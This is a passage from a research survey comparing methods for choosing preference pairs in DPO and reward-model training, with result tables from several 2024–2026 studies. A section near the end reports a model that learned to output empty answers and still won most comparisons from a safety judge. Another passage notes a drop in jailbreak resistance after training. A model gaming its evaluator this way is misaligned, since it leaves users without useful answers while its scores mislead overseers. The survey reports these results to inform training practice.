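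Let $d$ be the number of features and $\Delta$ the smallest gap between a best answer and any worse one, over all prompts. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, Ji and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{d^2}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{labels} \le \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Neither bound grows with the number of prompts, so the learner eventually stops requesting labels. Halving $\Delta$ doubles the bound on regret and quadruples the bound on labels. Regret here counts only the chosen answer, not the random one, on the grounds that users will pick whichever they prefer. The proof again assumes a weighted sum of known features, and setting the threshold requires knowing $\Delta$.

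The practical version, ADPO, adapts this to DPO by using the score gap implied by the policy as a measure of confidence. If the gap is smaller than 1.5, which means neither answer's predicted chance of winning reaches 82%, a human labels the pair. If the gap is larger, ADPO trains on the policy's own prediction as if it were the label. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed, but the text and results fit this description.) At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every implied gap is zero and all the early pairs need labels.

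This measure of confidence is cruder than the one in the theory, because it doesn't separate model uncertainty from noise. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs don't cover ADPO.

They tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 62,000 pairs. The average in this table covers six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

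| Training | Labels used | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 27.9 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 30.2 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| ADPO without its own predictions | 43,000 | 58.5 | 41.8 | 28.8 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 28.5 |

ADPO matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO did almost as well when it stopped after 35,700 labels, so the second half of the labels added very little in this test. When Ji and colleagues kept the selection but discarded the confident pairs instead of training on them, the model did no better on average than DPO stopped early, even though it used more labels. The gain seems to come from the extra training on the model's own predictions, and there is little evidence that choosing uncertain pairs helped.

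Those predictions also had mixed effects. ADPO's lead over full DPO came entirely from TruthfulQA, and it averaged slightly lower on the other five benchmarks. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 cut the number of labels to 16,000 and raised the TruthfulQA score to 48.4, but the mathematics score fell to 20.4, well below the model's starting score.

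## Choosing pairs with a large quality gap

In the wine stain example, rules based on uncertainty would usually skip the pair of A (the clear list of steps) and D (the hot iron), because nearly everyone would prefer A. Such a pair may still suit DPO, which trains directly on the two texts.

### The delta learning hypothesis

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference in quality between two answers, which they call the delta, can be enough to improve a model even if neither answer is better than what the model already writes. Imitating the better answer might make the model worse, but learning to prefer it to an even weaker answer can help.

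The paper's simplest test counts bold section headings. A small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. After fine-tuning on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Training on the reversed pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with three headings on both sides left it near its original level, at 6.1. The model learned from the pairs whether to add or remove headings, but they contained no information about when to stop.

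A simplified mathematical model suggests why weak examples can help. Represent each model by a direction $\theta$ of length 1, and let $\theta^*$ be the perfectly accurate one. Training a student to prefer a stronger teacher's labels ($\theta_c$) to a weaker teacher's ($\theta_r$) moves it along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, and

$$(\theta_c - \theta_r) \cdot \theta^* = \alpha_c - \alpha_r > 0$$

where $\alpha$ measures how closely each teacher agrees with $\theta^*$. The difference therefore points partly towards the truth, however weak the teachers are. It also contains their mistakes, but in a space with many dimensions these rarely reinforce the student's own. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

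The main experiment started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. In the standard recipe for the next stage, GPT-4o scores answers from strong models, at a cost of about $10,000. For each of about 265,000 prompts, Geng and colleagues instead collected one answer from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters and one from a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion. They always marked the larger model's answer as better, so they needed no labels from people or a judge model.

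| Preference training | Average over 11 benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Standard recipe | 63.0 |

Qwen 3B itself averages 57.5, so the trained model ended up well above the model that had supplied its better examples.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers on a five-point scale. Results improved until the average gap in ratings reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairings made the trained model worse, both with the 72B model's answers preferred, once over the 32B model's and once over the 14B model's. In both cases, even the rejected answers were much better than the trained model's own, so DPO may have taught it to avoid good behaviour.

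### ActiveUltraFeedback

Size is only a rough guide to the quality of a single answer. *ActiveUltraFeedback* instead predicts the quality of every answer and uses the predictions to choose pairs. Its developers, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, compared nine ways of choosing on about 60,000 prompts. They processed the prompts in batches of 64, as follows:

1. Thirty open models from 12 families, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, each write an answer to every prompt. A random instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest adds variety.
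2. An ensemble of 20 small networks scores the answers. The average is the predicted score, and the spread sets a lower and an upper bound.
3. The selection rule picks two of the 30 answers.
4. A simulated judge, Qwen 3 235B, rates both answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. The answer with the higher average wins.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels collected so far.

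The researchers then tested each finished set of pairs in two ways. They trained a new reward model on the pairs and measured its accuracy on RewardBench 2. Separately, they trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on the pairs with DPO and averaged its scores on GSM8K, TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The ensemble helped choose the pairs but was not used in either test.

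### Rules that look for contrast

Two of the nine rules are new. Double reverse Thompson sampling draws a plausible score for each answer from between its bounds and takes the answer with the highest. It then draws again and takes the answer with the lowest. DeltaUCB involves no random draws. It picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap,

$$\max_{i \neq j}\ (u_i - l_j)$$

where $u_i$ is the upper bound for one answer and $l_j$ is the lower bound for the other.

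MaxMinLCB, an earlier rule, is designed to keep regret low, so both answers it picks should end up near the top in quality. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) describes it as a game in which the leader picks the option with the best worst-case result against any rival, and the follower picks the rival that produces that worst case. Pásztor and Krause also worked on ActiveUltraFeedback, so they were testing their own method against the new ones.

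To see how the rules differ, suppose the ensemble's ranges for the wine stain answers are 1.7 to 2.3 for A, 1.1 to 2.1 for B, −0.7 to 1.7 for C, and −1.4 to −0.6 for D.

| Rule | Pair chosen |
| --- | --- |
| Double Thompson sampling | A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | A and B |
| Infomax (widest range for the predicted preference) | B and C |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | A and D 86% of the time, otherwise almost always B and D |
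| DeltaUCB | A and D |

The new rules still explore. If C's range were −1.5 to 2.5, DeltaUCB would choose C and D, because C might then be the best of the four.

### Results

The table shows the judge's average ratings of the winning and losing answers, followed by the gains over the starting model. The starting model scored 0.506 on the four benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. DeltaQwen always pairs Qwen 3 32B with Qwen 3 0.6B and marks the larger model's answer as better.

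| Rule | Winners' rating | Losers' rating | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
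| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good answers, but the losing answers were nearly as good as the winning ones, and DPO gained less from these pairs than from random pairs. DeltaQwen's winning answers were hardly better than those from random selection, yet DPO gained three times as much from its pairs as from random ones. The wider quality gap is the obvious explanation, but DeltaQwen's winning answers also all came from one model, which may have made them easier to learn from.

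Infomax often chose small, older models because their erratic quality was hard to predict. This improved the reward model but gave DPO mediocre winners and a modest quality gap. The near-top rules produced worse reward models than random selection. This differs from Google DeepMind's 2024 result, where the reward model only had to find the best of 100 answers from one language model.

The new rules may not produce better reward models than random selection. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the average gains on RewardBench 2 fell to +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as random selection's gain in its single run. The gains after DPO also fell, to +0.114 and +0.101, but were still more than twice random selection's. Both rules also beat random selection by a wide margin after DPO with three other sets of prompts.

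Both rules also reduced the number of labels needed. DPO produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either rule than with 60,000 random pairs. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full set without active selection. However, collecting 10,000 labels this way requires generating 300,000 answers, 280,000 of which go unused.

### Why near-top pairs gave DPO so little

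*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that the implied score gap is zero for every pair at the start of DPO, so all pairs start with the same weight, however large their quality gap. But they change the policy in different directions. Raising the probability of A and lowering that of D both encourage clear, safe advice. The effects of raising A and lowering B mostly cancel out, and what remains may be little more than a preference for shorter answers.

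Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that makes this more precise. If the winners and losers are independent draws from two distributions, the policy that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{win}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{lose}}(y)}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

If every answer is as common among the losers as among the winners, the ratio is always 1 and the policy doesn't change. A rule that mostly picks pairs in which both answers are excellent comes close to this.

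Yet Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the winners matters far more than the gap. They also trained Tülu 3 8B SFT. When they kept the winners fixed and widened the gap by using worse losers, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. When they kept the gap roughly constant and used better winners, it rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

The two sets of results can be reconciled because even the narrower gaps in the fixed-winner tests were already large. They were 1.3 and 1.9 points on a reward model's scale, so if those scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, the better answer would win 79% or 87% of the time. Pan and colleagues agree that DPO learns little from nearly identical distributions, and that making the losers worse has limited value once the contrast is sufficient. Two other results fit this explanation. One is the plateau reported by Geng and colleagues. The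 other comes from a rule in ActiveUltraFeedback that had the judge rate all 30 answers and paired the best with the worst. Its average gap was the largest, at 3.3 points, but its gain after DPO was +0.111, slightly below those of the new rules.

Findings still differ on whether better winners help once they match the model's own level. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit, whereas Pan and colleagues found that better winners continued to help.

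### How large a gap, and in what?

Requiring a large gap can leave few candidate pairs. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, requiring a gap of at least one point left 148,764 pairs, while raising the minimum to five points left only 1,815. DeltaUCB avoids this problem by taking the most promising pair for each prompt, however small the gap.

Large gaps may also help with reasoning tasks. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paired solutions to mathematics problems from a 32-billion-parameter model with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. A judge rated each solution on five aspects of its reasoning. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps gave about the same accuracy on hard problems as training on all 16,500, within 0.65 points of 60%. The gap in how logically each step followed from the one before was the most reliable guide for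 choosing pairs. However, they compared these subsets with the full set rather than with 5,000 random pairs, which might have worked as well. The judge also had to rate every solution before the selection, so this method shortens training but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

Lee and colleagues also trained on pairs in which an incorrect solution was preferred to a correct one. Accuracy in mathematics still improved slightly, as it did with every other combination of correct and incorrect solutions, which is hard to explain if the gap drives learning. They conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. Geng and colleagues, however, found that it mattered which answer was preferred. When they reversed their pairs of ordinary answers, average performance fell by 0.7 points instead of rising by 0.4.

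An overall gap can also hide an opposite gap in one quality. Qwen 3B is better than Qwen 1.5B on most benchmarks but worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. After training on pairs that favoured Qwen 3B, Tülu's resistance to jailbreaks fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. The standard recipe also lowered it, to 79.1%, so the training prompts may be partly responsible.

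Pairs with a small quality gap can still be useful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that they can destabilise preference training but still help if the model learns to imitate the winner instead. Its method does this for close pairs and uses a preference loss for the rest. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends training on the pairs with the smallest gaps. But it measures the gap implied by an already trained policy, and that gap may be small even when a judge sees a clear difference in quality.

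### Answers from other models and labels from a judge

None of the 30 models in ActiveUltraFeedback's pool was the model in training, so the answers were not on-policy. The pool also had an unusually wide range of quality. When the researchers changed its make-up, the gains from double reverse Thompson sampling after DPO changed a great deal:

| Models in the pool | Gain after DPO |
| --- | --- |
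| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

When the pool contained only large models, the rule did no better than the near-top rules had done with the full pool. Several answers from a single policy to the same prompt may also differ too little in quality, especially if the policy is uniformly good or bad. Developers could add answers from a weaker model, as Geng and colleagues did, but they would then be training partly on text unlike the policy's own.

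The simulated judge probably made the near-top rules look better than they would with human judges, because it ranked even very close answers in a definite order. But its preferences may also differ from people's. In a check on AlpacaEval data, its choices matched human labels 62.7% of the time.

A more basic problem is that if a rule does find pairs with large quality gaps, most of their labels are predictable. DeltaQwen used no labels and had the largest gain after DPO, so on ordinary prompts, choosing the texts may matter more than asking people to compare them. Labels were more useful for training reward models, where DeltaQwen did far worse than random selection.

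The ensemble also learns from the labels which answers are good. Here, its inputs already contained some of that information, because they came from a model trained to score answers. Predicting large gaps could take many more labels in a specialised field or a language with little training data.

### Changing the training method

The ranking of the rules depends on how the policy learns from the pairs. Melikidze and colleagues also tried two alternatives to DPO. IPO (identity preference optimisation) trains the policy towards a fixed gap between winner and loser, whereas DPO keeps pushing the gap wider. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference policy and scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, which corrects for length. The table gives the average gain on the four benchmarks and, in brackets, the average without AlpacaEval 2.

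| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | +0.046 (+0.036) | +0.123 (+0.027) | +0.166 (+0.057) |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 (+0.019) | +0.128 (+0.012) | +0.103 (−0.041) |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 (+0.013) | +0.007 (+0.005) | +0.007 (+0.003) |
| Infomax | +0.016 (+0.016) | −0.264 (−0.324) | +0.013 (+0.005) |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 (+0.083) | +0.158 (+0.064) | +0.181 (+0.070) |
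| DeltaUCB | +0.120 (+0.067) | +0.126 (+0.057) | +0.175 (+0.064) |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 (+0.077) | +0.098 (+0.040) | +0.145 (+0.049) |

Random pairs with SimPO produced a larger gain than any selection rule did with DPO. With SimPO, double reverse Thompson sampling beat random selection by only 0.015, about the standard deviation between repeated runs. Double Thompson sampling, DeltaUCB and random selection performed almost equally with IPO. A developer who already has a large set of random pairs might therefore gain more by changing the training method than by choosing new pairs.

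However, the figures in brackets show that much of this recovery came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. On the other three benchmarks, double Thompson sampling did slightly worse with IPO than with DPO, and with SimPO it left the model worse than before training. The two new rules did better than random selection on those benchmarks under all three methods. They also reached their best results with far fewer labels than random selection and double Thompson sampling, which needed large datasets to do well.

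The quality gap can't explain all of these differences. MaxMinLCB's winners and losers had almost the same average ratings as double Thompson sampling's, yet MaxMinLCB gained almost nothing with IPO, while double Thompson sampling gained 0.128. Melikidze and colleagues attribute DeltaQwen's weaker results with IPO and SimPO to a lack of variety, since all its answers come from the same two models. MaxMinLCB may have a similar weakness, because it makes no random draws and strongly favours the largest, most recent models.

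## Active selection against random choice in DPO

Rules that favor large quality gaps beat random choice in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where 30 models of very different strengths supplied the answers. A developer who wants on-policy data has only the policy's own answers, which are more alike. Several teams have designed selection rules for this situation, some of which use the scores that the policy implies under DPO.

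### Betting on large margins

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, combined a measure for prompts with a measure for pairs. For prompts they used the entropy of the policy's answers, which is high when the answers vary a lot. They estimated it from $N = 8$ sampled answers:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_n \mid x)$$

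The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens (words or parts of words), so this measure also favours prompts that invite long answers. At the same uncertainty per token, a 100-token answer counts twice as much as a 50-token one.

For pairs they used the margin between the two implied scores:

$$|\hat{r}(y_1) - \hat{r}(y_2)|$$

Here $\hat{r}(y)$ is DPO's implied score, which rises as training makes an answer more likely.

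Under the full rule, the policy writes two answers to each of the prompts with the highest entropy, and the 128 pairs with the largest margins are labeled. Training then restarts from the original model, using all the labels collected so far.

The rule therefore selects pairs on which the policy seems most certain, whereas Ji and colleagues' ADPO requests a label only when the margin is small. Muldrew and colleagues wanted to catch confident mistakes, which get large weights because DPO weights each pair by the probability that the policy gave to the opposite result. With a margin of 2, the weight is 0.88 if the policy has the wrong winner and 0.12 if it has the right one. A near-tie has a weight of about 0.5 either way. Pairs with large margins therefore have a higher average weight than near-ties only if the policy is wrong about more than half of them. If it is wrong 12% of the time, as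 a margin of 2 implies, the average weight is 0.21.

Muldrew and colleagues found many confident mistakes among the selected pairs. But the rule may also work for the simpler reason that two answers with very different implied scores are probably quite different texts, and DPO learns more from pairs with a clear contrast.

The experiments tested the rule on two models with about 800 million parameters each. One had to complete film reviews positively, and the other had to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results. The table gives win rates averaged over nine runs, against the original model's output for reviews and human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

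| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Choosing by margin beat random choice by one to six points. On summaries, 256 labels chosen by margin did as well as 512 chosen at random. Adding entropy didn't help consistently, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone. With only the first 128 labels, the rules did not clearly differ, as expected, because every margin is zero before training.

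### Measuring uncertainty with gradients

A large margin may rest on many labels or on almost none. To tell these cases apart, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIVEDPO*, use gradients. The gradient of an answer's score is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, that measures how much the score would change if training adjusted that weight slightly. Let $g$ be the difference between the gradients of the two answers in a pair. ActiveDPO picks the pair with the largest

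$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad V = \sum_i g_i g_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over the pairs already chosen. This is close to Das and colleagues' rule, with gradients in place of fixed features. A pair scores highly if a label on it would change the model in a direction that earlier labels have hardly touched. The method updates $V$ after each choice, without waiting for the label, which helps to keep near-copies out of a batch.

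A full gradient is as large as the model, so ActiveDPO calculates gradients only for a small set of add-on weights (LoRA) and compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It also rescales the gradients to the same magnitude, because the length of an answer would otherwise affect the choice. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the predicted score gap, but only for very wide networks of a simpler kind than language models.

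ActiveDPO was tested on three models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters, on summarizing Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions. In each round, the policy wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 3,000 pairs, and the selection rule chose 50 of those pairs. Reward models fitted to human preferences supplied the labels and scored the trained policies.

ActiveDPO generally achieved higher average rewards than random choice, Das and colleagues' rule and Muldrew and colleagues' rule. Lin and colleagues show the gains only as curves, so there is no single number to compare with other studies. With Llama 2 on Reddit summaries, the lead had disappeared by the last round. Lin and colleagues say that selection rules tend to perform more alike on larger models. Their comparison with Das and colleagues' rule is uneven because that rule, unlike the others, did not get fresh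 answers from the updated policy.

Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well with Gemma but worse than random choice with Llama 2. Lin and colleagues suggest that pairs with large margins are useful early in training, when the policy ranks many of them wrongly. Later the policy ranks most of them correctly, so their labels add little. The weights calculated above are consistent with this.

Another of their tests supports using the policy itself to choose pairs. They fine-tuned Gemma on two datasets, then trained both versions on the same three sets of preference labels. One of these sets produced the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other.

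### Sharing the labelling with the model

For questions with a definite answer, a model's consistency is another guide to uncertainty. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) has the model solve each question eight times. Its method, CoAct, pairs a solution that reaches the most common final answer with one that reaches the least common, and provisionally labels the first as better. If at least four or five of the eight solutions agree, depending on the dataset, CoAct normally accepts this label.

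An outside labeller checks 300 pairs per round. In the main experiments, the labeller was GPT-5, which was given the correct answers. Half of the pairs it checks have the least agreement. The other half have high agreement but involve questions unlike those on which the labeller has already confirmed the model's choice. These checks were worthwhile because, by the fourth round, more than 80% of the high-agreement pairs picked this way for Llama 3 had the wrong winner. CoAct also has the model write new questions similar to ones it has answered correctly.

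Xu and colleagues report average gains of 13.3 points on GSM8K (school mathematics), 8.2 on MATH (competition problems) and 13.2 on a set of physics questions. But these are gains over the untrained models. Random choice with the same 300 outside labels per round also improved them, as this table of accuracy after four rounds shows:

| Questions | Model | Untrained | Random | CoAct, selection only | Full CoAct |
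| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 34.6% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 4.6% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Physics | Llama 3 8B | 7.7% | 9.6% | 13.5% | 16.0% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 3 4B | 88.4% | 93.6% | Not tested | 94.8% |
| MATH | Qwen 3 4B | 69.2% | 70.9% | Not tested | 75.7% |
| Physics | Qwen 3 4B | 35.9% | 44.1% | Not tested | 54.0% |

The average lead over random choice is 5.6 points, about half the headline gain. This lead doesn't come from selection alone, because full CoAct trained on 865 to 1,792 pairs per round, most of which the model had labelled itself. Without those labels and the new questions, CoAct beat random choice by only 1.8 points on GSM8K and not at all on MATH. The 3.9-point lead in physics amounts to six of the 156 test questions.

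Xu and colleagues also compared CoAct with a margin rule they attribute to Muldrew and colleagues. Their version beat random choice in four of the six tests, even though it picks the smallest margins and the original picks the largest. If both rules can beat random choice, their gains may not come from the size of the margin.

### A larger test against random choice

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage rule on newer models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were harmlessness (responding safely to prompts that may invite harm), helpfulness and following general instructions. Every candidate came from the current policy. The two-stage rule and random choice had the same label budget, about 10,000 pairs per run judging by the training settings, and each experimental setting had three runs.

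The researchers used several simulated judges to see whether the result depended on the source of the labels. In each setting (a combination of task, judge and model), the same judge labelled the pairs and determined the trained model's win rate against the model before DPO. The table shows the number of settings in which random choice had a higher average win rate than active selection.

| Judge | Type | Settings | Random choice ahead |
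| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | Small, weak reward model | 9 | 7 |
| Skywork | Strong reward model | 9 | 4 |
| Beaver | Reward model from safety research | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5 family | General language models | 6 | 6 |
| All | | 27 | 17 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the spread between runs, but they don't favour active selection. With the full GPT-5 as judge, Qwen 2.5 7B won 54.7% of comparisons after training on random pairs and 49.0% after training on actively selected ones, so active selection left it no better than before DPO.

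Active selection beat random selection by more than two points in only six settings. In all six, training on random pairs also reduced the model's average accuracy on standard benchmarks by more than nine points.

### Runs that collapsed

Oh and colleagues measured general ability on seven benchmarks covering subjects such as science and common sense. They single out Gemma 2B on harmlessness as the clearest case of active selection helping. The model lost 9.55 points under Beaver and 12.35 under DeBERTa when trained on random pairs, but kept nearly all of its ability with active selection. Similar losses occurred in other settings, including some that used active selection. This table lists every setting in which either method lost more than nine points on average, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

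| Task | Judge | Model | Change with random pairs | Change with active selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma 2B | −9.55 (15.90) | +0.06 (0.36) |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | −12.35 (14.08) | −0.39 (0.84) |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | −11.54 (16.03) | −0.88 (0.95) |
| General instructions | DeBERTa | Llama 3.2 3B | +1.11 (0.57) | −9.42 (18.90) |
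| General instructions | Skywork | Llama 3.2 3B | −10.44 (17.88) | −0.68 (0.72) |
| General instructions | Skywork | Qwen 3 1.7B | −9.44 (15.78) | −9.50 (14.57) |
| General instructions | Skywork | Gemma 2B | −9.63 (17.11) | −9.40 (16.83) |

The large standard deviations suggest that a single run usually caused the loss. For Gemma under Beaver, the figures fit one run that lost about 28 points and two that lost almost nothing. If every large average loss in the table reflects one collapsed run, random choice had six collapses in 81 runs and active selection had three. Those are too few collapses to tell whether active selection prevents them. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variance in fragile settings, but they don't recommend it as a default.

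### Winning with empty answers

A collapsed model can still have a high win rate. During one of the Gemma runs with Beaver as judge, Oh and colleagues tracked 16 sample answers:

| Training step | Average length (characters) | Empty answers | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | Not reported |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | Not reported |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | Not reported |
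| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | Above 70% |

A judge trained to assess safety probably rewarded the empty answer because it can't contain anything harmful. If this was one of the three runs with random pairs, whose average win rate was 55%, then the other two averaged less than 48%. Anyone choosing among those three runs by average win rate could easily have picked the model that no longer wrote anything.

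Training against DeBERTa produced a different failure. When asked what naphthalene does, one Llama model replied with a claim about an election. The damage was not always limited to one bad run. After training on random pairs, Qwen 3 1.7B won 98% of harmlessness comparisons under DeBERTa but lost 5.3 points of benchmark accuracy, with little variation between runs.

None of this happened with the GPT-5 judges, where average accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 points. A better judge may do more to prevent collapse than a better selection rule. However, the runs with those judges also used a lower learning rate, which could explain some of the difference.

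Choosing pairs only to improve preference scores can make a model lose more general ability than choosing them at random. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5% of a harmlessness dataset. The model lost 1.1 points of general ability when the 5% was chosen at random, and 3.0 to 5.4 points when it was chosen by three rules that considered only preference learning. With their own rule, which is also designed to protect general ability, the model lost 0.9 points and had the largest gain in preference accuracy.

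That rule avoids pairs whose answers differ greatly in length and pairs in which the original model already strongly favoured one answer. The dataset was also split into fifths by how risky that prior preference made each pair. Training on the riskiest fifth lowered ability by 3.5 points, compared with 0.1 for the safest. All of these pairs already had labels, so the study shows how to train on labelled pairs with less damage rather than how to collect fewer of them.

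### The cost of choosing

Each cycle of labelling and training took 181 seconds with Oh and colleagues' active rule and 9 seconds with random choice, on the same type of GPU. The extra time goes into generating and scoring more candidates. ActiveDPO needs even more computation per candidate because it also calculates gradients.

Oh and colleagues consider a twentyfold increase hard to justify. Lin and colleagues answer such objections by arguing that human labels usually cost far more than computing. If each cycle includes 64 labeled pairs, as the training settings suggest, active selection adds 2.7 seconds of GPU time per label. For a run with 10,000 labels, that is about seven and a half hours, or $30 at a rental price of $4 an hour.

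The selection rule would add little to the cost of a contract for human labels, and could easily pay for itself by saving even a few per cent of them. The added cost is proportionally large when a small reward model supplies the labels almost for free. The stronger objection is that the rule brought no consistent benefit in this study.

### Do strong models make selection unnecessary?

Oh and colleagues think a well-pretrained model already writes informative candidates. In their view, DPO mainly adjusts the style of the answers, and random pairs provide enough variety to teach it. This view would also explain why the original gains came from models with under a billion parameters.

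Xu and colleagues likewise report that selection rules differ less when the starting model is strong. On GSM8K, the gap between the best and worst methods after four rounds was 9.0 points for Llama 3 and 1.3 for Qwen 3. But Qwen had started at 88%, which left little room to improve. On MATH and the physics questions, where Qwen had more room, its gap was larger than that of the weaker Llama model.

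A pool can also be informative on average yet contain some pairs much more useful than others. When Asghari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on its own fresh answers, pairs chosen by ensemble variance clearly beat random pairs. Pretraining alone therefore doesn't make selection unnecessary. A weak selection rule could explain Oh and colleagues' result just as well. Their rule uses margins from a single policy, and a margin can be large because the policy has learned something or because it is overconfident.

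The amount of training may matter too. Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 labels, while Oh and colleagues compared the policies after training on about 10,000. If large margins help only early in training, as Lin and colleagues suggest, a saving in the first few hundred labels could have disappeared by then.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. They don't know whether the result would hold at 70 billion or more. Better pretraining could leave even less for selection to add at that size, but training might also behave differently. Their simulated judges may also have helped random choice, because random pairs from a single policy include some near-duplicates, and human labels on those would mostly have been wasted.
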